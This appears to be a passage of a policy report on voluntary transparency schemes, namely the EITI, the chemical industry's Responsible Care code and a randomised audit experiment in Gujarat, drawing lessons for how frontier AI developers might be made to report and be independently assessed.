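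By January 2024 the Philippines was taking part again under a new government, and the EITI had begun to reassess the country's treatment of civil society. EITI's *Targeted assessment of the Philippines* (2024) raised the mark for this from "partly met" to "mostly met", or from 30 points to 60. The assessors found no breaches in the period they reviewed. Everyone they consulted thought conditions had improved, though some warned that red-tagging was institutionalised and that isolated cases might persist.

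The EITI's corrective actions probably contributed little to the improvement. The national group had set up a committee and commissioned a report on civic freedoms, but the report was unfinished and progress on the wider action plan was limited. People told the assessors that officials' tone had changed and that a "heavy-handed security focus" had ended, which seem like effects of the change of government. Still, the EITI had remained willing to work with the Philippines. In 2025 the country agreed to host the next EITI global conference, which the EITI later postponed because of conflict in the Gulf.

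### Burkina Faso's exit in 2026

Burkina Faso left the EITI without having been suspended. Its finance minister, Aboubakar Nacanabo, wrote to the EITI's chair, Maria van der Hoeven, on 3 December 2026, and the EITI announced the withdrawal the next day. Van der Hoeven expressed regret, and the executive director said the country could apply to rejoin, according to GhanaMMA's *Burkina Faso quits global mining transparency body* (2026).

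Nacanabo argued that since 2023 the EITI had drifted away from matching company payments with government receipts. He also said the EITI's remarks about civic freedom and restrictions on Western broadcasters were unfounded. Levalois (2026), in *Industries extractives : Le Burkina Faso justifie son retrait de l’Initiative ITIE*, quotes him accusing the EITI of using such allegations to cast doubt on Burkina Faso's 2023 report.

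He was right that the EITI's scope had grown. The 2023 Standard covers greenhouse gas emissions, carbon taxes and subsidies, none of which helps to compare two sets of payment records. But civil society had participated in the EITI since long before 2023, and the EITI had hardly been harsh towards Burkina Faso. EITI's *Le Burkina Faso obtient un score global modéré* (2023) records that the Board's 2023 decision made allowance for two coups in the previous year and awarded the country 75.5 points. According to Mines Actu, the next Validation was due to begin on 1 January 2026.

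A national secretariat that answers to the president and prime minister will take over the work. It is meant to trace mining revenue and check whether companies meet their tax, environmental and local purchasing or hiring obligations. It might catch underpayments that reconciliation would miss. But the cabinet's announcement did not mention seats for companies or civil society, and an office under the president is poorly placed to expose an official who diverts the money after the government receives it.

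Burkina Faso's withdrawal also fits a wider change in how the country is run. The military government has dissolved all political parties and begun a state-backed push to refine gold at home. CRIDEM's *Le Burkina Faso va quitter l'Initiative pour la transparence*, which reproduces a Radio France Internationale report, quotes an expert who was surprised only that the country had not left sooner. Probably no penalty or concession by the EITI would have kept the country as a member.

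### Companies that supported the EITI and withheld their figures

Companies are a closer parallel to frontier AI developers than countries are. Oil and mining companies can become EITI "supporting companies", which publicly endorse the initiative and agree to a list of expectations. One expectation is that they publish their taxes and other payments to governments for each project, even in countries outside the EITI, or explain why they cannot. Supporting companies can win seats on the Board, but the rules for suspending countries with low scores do not apply to them.

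The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in the United States, which implemented the EITI from March 2014 to November 2017. Several supporting companies, including ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips, refused to report under the procedures that the American multi-stakeholder group had agreed on. The EITI's chair later called it "unprecedented" for supporting companies to consciously decide not to report.

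When the government withdrew, it said American law prevented compliance with the Standard. Global Witness, a campaign group, replied that the real obstacle was ExxonMobil's and Chevron's preference for secrecy. The chair treated the companies' silence as a choice, which supports at least part of that reply. Asked to respond, ExxonMobil (2017) pointed to an article by one of its vice presidents, who wrote that the company supported both the EITI and work with other groups to make government revenues more transparent.

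Brian, Taylor and Ross, three civil society participants in the American process, asked the EITI to remove the companies from its Board. They argued that the trouble would not have arisen if supporters had been required to disclose their own payments. The Board did not remove the companies. Chevron stayed until June 2022, and ExxonMobil won another term in 2023.

A second attempt concerned one person, Matthew Gobush, an ExxonMobil executive and alternate member of the EITI Board. In February 2021 the American branch of Publish What You Pay, an international coalition of transparency campaigners, filed a complaint against him. American regulators had been writing a rule on how oil and mining companies must disclose payments to governments. According to public records, Gobush attended at least four meetings with them alongside the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that opposed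 the detailed project-level reporting in the EITI Standard. One record listed him among the association's representatives. This is strong evidence that he sided with the association, although attendance lists do not show what he personally argued.

The Board met on 30 June and again failed to reach consensus. The chair, Helen Clark, then declared the complaint closed, and Gobush remained a member. In a statement that EITI published, the Board's civil society members said that Gobush's membership should have ended and called for companies to face "review, scoring, and sanctions". Disagreement also left the accused party's status unchanged in the Philippine case eight months later.

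Publish What You Pay, a coalition of campaigners, suspended its participation in the EITI after 18 years and said companies had possibly captured it, according to Bloomberg's *Exxon rift prompts advocacy group to leave tax rules alliance*. A scheme that protects a member from punishment can therefore lose the people who make its reports believable. The break was not complete, since Magno, whose organisation belonged to the coalition, was present when the Board made its Philippine decision in February 2022.

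The complaint may also have done some good. Clark promised to strengthen the expectations for companies and consider consequences for those that did not meet them. The EITI set new expectations in 2022 and published detailed results for individual companies in 2023, two years after civil society had asked for them. In an article published by Publish What You Pay, two civil society Board members complained that the results came out just after the June conference that chose the new Board, too late to influence the choice. Before the vote, campaigners had urged members to walk out if ExxonMobil stayed on the ballot. Argus Media's *NGOs want Exxon off transparency group board* (2023) reported that a 2021 assessment had found ExxonMobil to be the only oil and gas company on the Board that was not meeting every expectation.

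Chevron quit on 28 September 2023, after ConocoPhillips had already left. It told Clark that it wanted to focus on environmental and social reporting and on the financial disclosures legally required where it operated. EITI said Chevron would still take part in national groups and report in EITI countries. The two Board members thought Chevron was probably avoiding scrutiny. Both explanations could be true, because a company that must report by law gains less from a voluntary label and has less reason to put up with criticism to keep it.

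In September 2024 Chevron disclosed that it had paid $6.25 billion to Nigeria, Angola and Equatorial Guinea in 2023, about three times what it paid in the United States (Bloomberg 2024). Chevron had supported the EITI for twenty years without publishing such figures, and did so for the first time in a filing that American law required.

ExxonMobil's record improved for a similar reason. According to EITI's *Assessment of Company Expectations 2025/26* (2026), the company now meets seven of nine expectations. It met the one on project-level payments in countries outside the EITI with a report prepared under the same American law. Oxfam America had complained that regulators weakened the law's final rule in line with what ExxonMobil and its allies proposed. The EITI's staff did not verify whether the report's breakdown by project was detailed enough. No such report existed for ExxonMobil's purchases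 of oil, gas and minerals from governments, and the company declined to disclose them in line with the EITI's guidelines, saying that the operations were complex and the data commercially sensitive.

### What separated repair from exit

A member facing a penalty can fix the problem, accept the penalty or leave, and it will fix the problem if that is the least burdensome option. Guyana and Azerbaijan both faced temporary suspension, so their penalties were about equally severe. To fix its problem, Guyana had to pay a consultant and do some administrative work. Azerbaijan would have had to let its critics organise and raise money, which an authoritarian government may regard as a threat to its survival.

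The kind of rule may also affect whether governments stay. Governments have little basis for calling a deadline biased, whereas Azerbaijan, the Philippines and Burkina Faso all accused the EITI of straying from its mandate or relying on bad evidence about civil society. Clearer rules might remove that argument, but they would not necessarily keep governments in. The EITI's clear rules mostly cover problems that are easy to fix, and no case in this record combines a purely mechanical rule with a fix that a government badly wanted to avoid.

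The Board suspended Azerbaijan but not the Philippines, which had similar failings, and both countries left. The Philippines later returned, while Azerbaijan was still outside at the end of 2025. The Philippines may have returned because it was treated more gently or because an election had changed its government, and two countries are too few to tell which.

The EITI's 2025 rule calls for corrective actions before suspension when a country gets a middling mark for civil society. The EITI Board had already tried this approach with Azerbaijan in 2016 and, as a compromise, with the Philippines in 2022. Azerbaijan made changes that the Board found insufficient, and it quit when it was suspended. The Philippine government quit about four months before its review.

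Leaving is even easier for a company. When Chevron left, it gave up a label but kept its oil fields and its seats in national groups, and it still had a legal duty to report. A frontier AI developer that left a voluntary reporting scheme would likewise keep its models and customers, unless customers, insurers or a government had made membership a condition of something it needed.

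## What the transparency initiative changed in member countries

A government has more to lose by leaving the EITI if membership benefits it. The EITI's executive director, Mark Robinson, wrote in the progress report for 2025 that there is "growing evidence that transparency is delivering tangible results". The evidence has grown and some of it is favourable, but the better studies have conflicting results on corruption, the problem the EITI is best known for fighting. The gains in investment and revenue are more consistent, but they may come more from the reputation of being a member than from the contents of the published reports.

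### Why the effects are hard to measure

Governments choose whether to join the initiative. Fenton Villar (2022), in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, shows that in 2002, before any country had committed to the EITI, future members already differed sharply from other developing countries in income, dependence on aid and perceived corruption. If corruption later falls faster among members, the EITI may have reduced it, or it may have fallen faster in those countries anyway.

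Governments also tend to adopt several reforms at once. A new government might join the EITI, replace the head of customs and accept a loan that requires outside audits, all in the same year. Any of these could explain a fall in corruption the year after. Matching countries on their past does not help much, because the other reforms start when membership does.

Corruption leaves few records, so researchers rely on indices built from surveys of how corrupt a country seems. Each score covers a whole country, so it cannot distinguish theft of oil royalties from police bribery. The World Bank rescales its widely used index every year and cautions against comparing scores from different years. Perceptions can also improve while conduct stays the same. Zambian officials said they wanted to join the EITI partly to clear up misconceptions about corruption.

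### Fifty evaluations, few of them rigorous

*Has the EITI been successful?* (Lujala, Rustad and Le Billon, 2017) reviewed 50 evaluations and grouped their findings by the type of goal tested. The EITI had done best at establishing itself. It had 52 members, had made groups of officials, companies and campaigners a normal way to oversee mining, and had helped spread transparency as an international norm. Some of this evidence is thin. No study had measured how well known the EITI was, so the review counted Google results and found about twenty times as many as for the Global Reporting Initiative, an older disclosure scheme.

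The EITI had also met its goal of getting more countries to report on time and to a common standard. In many countries, it gave campaigners their first chance to question the government and companies directly about natural resources. But Lujala and colleagues found little systematic evidence that any of this had led to public debate or action. Campaigners often had little power within the national groups, and the discussions were mostly technical and seemed of little use to people living near a mine.

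The evidence was weakest on development. Corruption may have fallen in some countries, perhaps those with a strong civil society, but there was no sign of a general decline. Foreign investment and aid tended to rise after a country joined. There was little evidence that living standards had improved, and nobody had yet studied whether governments were collecting a larger share of the money from mining and oil.

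Counting evaluations gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which reviews evidence on development programmes, applied stricter criteria in its August 2020 paper, *The effect of transparency and accountability interventions in the extractive sector*. Only 18 impact evaluations and two systematic reviews met them, and half of the impact evaluations concerned the EITI. 3ie judged much of the existing research to be of "insufficient quality or rigour". Only one of the qualifying studies reported any costs, so nobody could say whether the EITI was good value compared with other ways of fighting corruption.

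### Whether corruption fell

*Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds* (2016) reports that the first 16 countries to comply with the EITI's rules did no better on most measures during compliance than before it, and no better than other countries. This early comparison used data from 1996 to 2014.

Fenton Villar got a more favourable result with a different index and comparison group. He compared how perceived corruption changed between 2002 and 2016 in 33 developing countries that had committed to the EITI and 45 that had not. He subtracted the non-members' average change from the members', which removes any trend that both groups share. This method is called difference-in-differences. His index combines 110 survey questions and keeps the same scale from year to year.

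In the simple version of this comparison, members improved by 0.025 standard deviations more than non-members, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely the countries' scores are spread.) Fenton Villar then weighted the non-members so that their 2002 averages matched the members' on income, aid, press freedom, corruption and several other characteristics. Against this reweighted group, the members' advantage grew to 0.347 standard deviations. He converts this to about 64% of members doing better than the average comparison country, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

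The advantage was slightly larger, at 0.391, for the 21 countries that the EITI had judged fully compliant. The countries with the most to gain from the EITI were also the most likely to comply, so the larger advantage does not show that compliance helped.

Fenton Villar's test on earlier data gives good reason to prefer the reweighted comparison. He ran both comparisons on the years 1997 to 2002, before the EITI existed, when a sound method should find no difference. The simple comparison found a difference between future members and other countries, and the reweighted one did not. He also calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to more than double a country's likelihood of joining to overturn his result. Still, the finding depends entirely on the reweighting. When he tried three more common corruption indices, most estimates were in the same direction, but they were not consistently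 significant.

López-Cazar, Papyrakis and Pellegrini (2020), in *The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and corruption in Latin America*, built a separate comparison for each country they studied. Their "synthetic" Peru is a weighted mix of countries that never joined the EITI, chosen so that its corruption scores track Peru's until Peru committed in 2005. Any later gap between the real and synthetic Peru is the estimated effect of the EITI. They did the same for Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras, and Trinidad and Tobago, using three measures of corruption and estimating the effect of each stage of membership separately.

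This produced 42 estimates, of which 27 showed no significant difference even at a lenient threshold of 10%. Of the other 15, 11 indicated more corruption and 4 indicated less. Trinidad and Tobago had three of the four improvements, but it also got worse on a different index. All the differences were fairly small.

These results are compatible with Fenton Villar's, since an average across 33 countries can hide five that did not improve. More than half of the member countries he studied were in Africa and the Middle East, and only seven were in Latin America and the Caribbean. Fenton Villar and Papyrakis also applied the synthetic method to Zambia in 2017 and found an improvement. But López-Cazar and colleagues note that it came after Zambia announced it would join and before it was accepted as a candidate. Countries work towards the disclosure requirements as candidates, so published figures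 are unlikely to explain an improvement that came earlier.

### Growth, revenue and investment

The economic results are more consistent. Pafadnam (2024), in *How does implementing the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) affect economic growth?*, compared 99 developing countries between 1995 and 2019. Because countries joined in different years, Pafadnam used a newer form of difference-in-differences that avoids using early members as the comparison for later ones, which can distort the results. Joining raised annual growth in income per head by 0.69 percentage points. The gains appeared one and two years after joining and again around the fifth and sixth years, but not in the long term.

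Pafadnam applied a similar method to government revenue from mining, oil and gas. An early version of the study, *Governance in extractive industries and resource revenue mobilization in developing countries* (2024), covered 67 countries, about half of them members. It found that the EITI raised this revenue by 1.84 percentage points of GDP, or $920 million a year in a $50 billion economy. A later version, *Does implementing the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) increase resource revenue* (2026), expanded the sample to 83 countries.

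Higher government revenue is the outcome closest to the EITI's original purpose, but it does not show that officials stole less. Pafadnam attributes the increase to a better investment climate, more foreign investment and more exports. A government can collect more because more mines are operating, even if officials steal the same share of the money.

Pafadnam and Fenton Villar disagree about whether the EITI reduced corruption. Fenton Villar found that it did, while Pafadnam lists its failure to do so among the possible reasons the growth effect faded. If Pafadnam is right, the EITI brought in money without reducing corruption.

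### A German-funded study that contradicts itself

In January 2026, consultants completed a study of how the EITI affects investment and corruption, funded by Germany's development ministry (BMZ). BMZ's *Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process* (2026) combines statistics on more than fifty countries with case studies of Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its account of foreign investment in the Congo differs between parts of the study.

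| Part of the study | Effect of the EITI on investment in the Congo |
|---|---|
| Summary of the statistics | 1.44, statistically significant |
| Summary of the case studies | No statistically significant gains yet |
| Chapter on all member countries | 1.44, statistically significant |
| Congo case study | 1.44 and "robust", but later in the same chapter "small" |
| Chapter on results | Changes not statistically significant |

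These statements can't all be true. The study measures investment on a logarithmic scale, on which 1.44 means that investment was about four times as high in the years of membership, after allowing for the other factors in the model. That is a large increase, and the study contains no second estimate that could explain the difference. The findings on Zambia are also inconsistent. The table on corruption shows a highly significant improvement there, but according to the case study, the statistics show no significant reduction.

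Even the favourable figure for the Congo is weak evidence. BMZ's consultants compared each country only with itself before it joined, using about 15 yearly observations and no non-members. The Congo joined in 2007, and this method could not distinguish an effect of the EITI from a rise in demand for the country's copper and cobalt. Of the 54 country estimates, eight were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, six showing higher investment and two lower. Chance alone would produce two or three. Iraq's coefficient of 27.45, taken literally, means that investment there grew by a factor of about 800 billion. That estimate is not statistically significant, but it is a reason to put little trust in the model's estimates for other countries.

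The stronger evidence on investment comes from Pafadnam and from a 2024 study in *Energy Policy*, which BMZ cites. That study covered 46 resource-rich countries over two decades and found that the EITI increased foreign investment, particularly where institutions were weak.

None of the mining companies the consultants interviewed named the EITI as a direct factor in deciding where to invest. The companies cared about geology, taxes, stable rules, security and infrastructure. The consultants suggest that membership helps indirectly, by improving a country's general reputation. That is plausible, but they interviewed only a handful of companies. The study's summary nevertheless cites the interviews as evidence that the signal sent by membership shaped investment decisions.

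### What the 2022 evaluation found

The *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022), which the EITI commissioned from the consultancies Voconiq and Square Circle, drew mainly on people's opinions of the initiative. The evaluators interviewed 176 people in ten countries, surveyed 137 EITI insiders and polled 3,107 citizens in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria. They concluded that the EITI's existence was valuable in itself, because in many countries the data and conversations would not otherwise exist. Most of the insiders worked on the EITI in their own countries, so some of this support is unsurprising.

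Their criticism is more striking given who paid them. They found "no sanctions or obvious drawbacks" for a country that stays out, gets only modest results in Validation, or joins and then leaves. They also saw why the Board might hesitate to expel a country. Expulsion would show that breaking the rules has consequences, but it would also close the forum where campaigners can press the government.

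This finding is hard to reconcile with Pafadnam's. If membership adds 0.69 percentage points to growth, leaving should have an obvious drawback. One explanation is that the benefit comes early. Pafadnam found no lasting effect on growth, so a country that joined fifteen years ago may lose little by leaving. Some of BMZ's interviewees described a similar decline in political benefits. They said governments join to signal reform, and one said that once they have done so, "it's easy for governments to let it wane".

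### Disclosure, follow-up or the signal

The timing suggests that much of the economic gain came from the signal that joining sent to investors and donors. Fenton Villar cites research showing that countries took 17 months on average to go from a public commitment to formal candidacy, and four more years to comply fully. Growth rose within a year or two of joining, when a typical country still had most of its disclosure work to do. Fenton Villar also found that corruption scores improved no more in countries that had been members longer. If the reports themselves were reducing corruption, their effect would probably grow as more were published. However, he warns that years of membership are a poor measure of progress because some governments stalled.

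Similarly, a frontier AI developer could gain good publicity just by joining a reporting scheme, before anyone had checked its reports. A scheme can reduce this problem by giving the valuable benefits of membership, such as access to government contracts, only to developers whose reports have passed a check.

EITI reports uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties in Nigeria, according to research that Fenton Villar cites. But the clearest changes in conduct came when a body with legal powers acted on the reports' findings. In the Congo, the state mining company Gécamines received advance payments from its partners that did not appear in the treasury's accounts. The national EITI office reported the payments, the country's Court of Accounts audited them, and such payments must now go through the finance ministry. BMZ's consultants heard this account in a country where they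 interviewed only two people, but the change in procedure is specific enough for others to confirm. In Zambia, state auditors planned an audit using gaps that the EITI had found in mining licences, and the audit identified further weaknesses.

Without that kind of follow-up, the same problems tended to continue. The Congo's 2021 EITI report showed that 40% of the royalties owed to two mining provinces had not arrived on time. Journalists and members of parliament took up the issue, but enforcement remained limited. Zambia's EITI reports had repeatedly documented late and incomplete transfers to local councils in mining areas. In 2021 the councils received about 7% of the country's mineral royalties, less than the year before, although copper prices had risen. Many of the people best placed to complain may not have known about the reports. When the Zambian branch of Publish What You Pay polled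 40 campaign groups that work on mining and oil, only ten were familiar with the EITI.

The evidence for follow-up therefore consists of a few well-described episodes, and the statistics that support the signal cannot show what investors were thinking. Disclosure by itself has the weakest support of the three as a cause of changed conduct, although the auditors in the Congo and Zambia needed the disclosures to know where to look. When 3ie searched in 2020 for rigorous studies of whether outside audits improve matters in this industry, it found none.

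## Company environmental reports with and without independent auditors

Researchers have tested outside checks more rigorously on pollution than on mining revenue. American chemical companies ran a voluntary safety and environment code for more than fifteen years before they had to bring in outside auditors, and adding the auditors made no measurable difference to emissions. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories already had outside auditors, economists changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. The new incentives made a large difference to what the auditors reported and some difference to what the factories emitted.

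### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

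The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that these practices specified what companies should do, but not what results they had to achieve. For example, members had to work on the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company set its own target and could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices.

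Member companies graded their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the forms. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish each other.

The code required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. To test this, campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about their policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review in which people from other chemical companies looked at a member's procedures.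 When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

### Members compared with non-members

A code without penalties could still work, because executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and companies might learn better techniques from each other. But a polluting company might also join to improve its reputation and then do very little. King and Lenox tested which effect was stronger.

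The study's data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Companies file the figures themselves, so the inventory is not an independent record. But the law requires the same figures from members and non-members, so the two groups can be compared.

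King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that companies must report to the government, because the inventory covers both poison gases and food colouring, and a simple total in pounds would have been misleading. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

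Companies that polluted more than others of their size and sector were more likely to be members. Large companies and those with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were also more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. Allowing for company size and other differences, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after the code began, while members' rose by less than 2.

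The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than these figures suggest. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members' slower progress relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant, though this test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox are more confident that members did not improve faster than non-members.

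The code's effect on emissions is hard to judge without a comparison group. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a typical member could truthfully have reported large reductions and credited the code for them. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). An AI developer could similarly credit its safety pledge for a fall in safety failures that had other causes.

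The code seems to have done more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its own regulation. Limiting such harm was one of the code's purposes.

Responsible Care may have had more success with accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Joining significantly reduced members' work-related accidents, according to Li and colleagues' summary. When Li and colleagues ran a similar test for 1995 to 2010, the advantage had disappeared, either because the code had stopped helping or because the rest of the industry had caught up.

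A company suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its emissions. That could explain why a code without penalties might reduce accidents but not pollution. AI developers have similarly mixed incentives. They lose business when a model deletes a customer's files, but many victims of a severe misuse would not be customers.

King and Lenox concluded that an industry code probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the code run by the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear code had far fewer members and a regulator that already knew the plants, so the chemical industry could not simply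 have copied it.

### Compulsory certification from 2005

The chemical association eventually brought in outsiders. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reported in 2006 that only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements by 2002, compared with 87% in 1988. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and there were calls for independent oversight. The association adopted certification after intense argument among its members. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

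From 2005, members had to have an outside audit firm certify their management systems. They had until the end of 2007 to get the first certificate and had to renew it every three years. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care RCMS Illustrating Progress and Performance Third Party Audits* explains that the association approves the audit firms and that a national accreditation board monitors them. The association can take up the case of a member that fails to complete its audits.

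*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. It followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change at member plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. Emissions were falling in both groups. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

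The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked procedures rather than emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in an early draft of the pollution study, write that a certified company had to show that it had procedures for setting environmental goals and assessing progress towards them. The standard set no limit on emissions, so a plant with excellent procedures but modest goals could have high emissions and still qualify for its certificate.

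The audits were also infrequent. *RC14001 & RCMS*, a page by the certifier DNV, says that one of the two available standards requires no audit between renewals, and that auditors visit the headquarters and a sample of sites. Members also appear to choose their own certifier. *Responsible Care Management System*, a page by the certifier NSF, invites companies to apply for certification or transfer it from another certifier. A certifier known to be strict may therefore lose clients to a more lenient one.

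Other research on certification is more favourable. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than other plants. But the certified plants had volunteered, and some may have done so because they already planned to improve. Responsible Care imposed certification on every member, including the reluctant ones, so it is a better guide to what happens when an existing scheme makes audits compulsory.

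### How plants in Gujarat bought clean audits

The Gujarat experiment concerned auditors who were supposed to measure pollution. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit an audit to the regulator every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, samples its air and water emissions, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator.

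The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed qualified staff and a new licence every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away the licence of any auditor that filed false reports.

Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely read them.

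To find out how inaccurate the reports were, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading would pass without looking suspiciously good, while the engineers found only 19% there.

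Across all pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings met the legal limit. The auditors reported that about 85% did, so about 29% of all readings were false passes. Anyone reading only the audit reports would have thought that the large majority of plants were obeying the law.

### What the experiment changed

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the ordinary system, and the other had different rules in 2009 and 2010.

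| | Ordinary system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
| Size of the fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors know to expect | Engineers re-measure a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
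| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The engineers usually visited within a couple of weeks of the auditor. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False passes fell by about 80%, from 29 to roughly 5 of every 100 readings. Some auditors still skewed their results. They reported 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

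Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it was working under the changed rules. The improvement therefore did not come from using better auditors. The firms that filed false reports were capable of filing accurate ones, so requiring licences or qualifications would not address the problem.

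About six months after the last audits, plants under the changed rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

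The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Honest audits gave these plants a strong reason to clean up, since plants more than ten times over a limit faced a closure notice or lost their electricity more than 70% of the time. The regulator seldom imposed these penalties on plants slightly over a limit, so they had little to fear from an honest report.

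The researchers tentatively estimate that the changed system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They warn that these numbers depend on strong assumptions.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Gujarat's ordinary arrangement, the audited company hires the auditor directly, as in every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

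Reputation can offset some of this pressure. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But a plant that wants an honest audit probably has little to hide, so the most reputable auditors may never audit the worst polluters.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditor, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently re-measured also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they expected checks there too.

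Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the audit scheme depend on each other. If nobody re-measured the readings, an auditor could accept a higher fee without doing more work. Repeat measurements would have little effect if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. If they are right, a scheme that copied only one of these features probably would not produce the same results.

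### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own assessor gives that assessor the same incentive to report favorably that plants in Gujarat gave their auditors, even if the assessor's staff are competent and well-meaning. A reporting scheme could instead collect fees from all its members, pay assessors from the pool and assign them to developers. The Gujarat study doesn't show whether companies would agree to fund such a pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

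Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. The Gujarat experiment had about 40 audit firms, all qualified to take the same standard samples, while AI has far fewer outside assessors with the necessary skills. An assessor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a scheme could assign auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing.

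Repeat measurements can check some safety claims but not others. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks. A second team can rerun the test if it has the same model version, tasks and settings. This is easier in one way than re-measuring a factory's smoke, because a stored model stays the same between visits and emissions do not. A checker who can see the original logs can also verify dates and quantities, such as when testing began or how many incidents staff recorded.

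But many of the most important claims have no agreed measurement. If a developer says its model would give a terrorist no meaningful help, two competent teams could test the claim with different tasks and volunteers and honestly disagree. Paying assessors for accuracy would be risky, since nobody would know the right answer. An assessor paid to agree with a second team might try to guess that team's conclusion.

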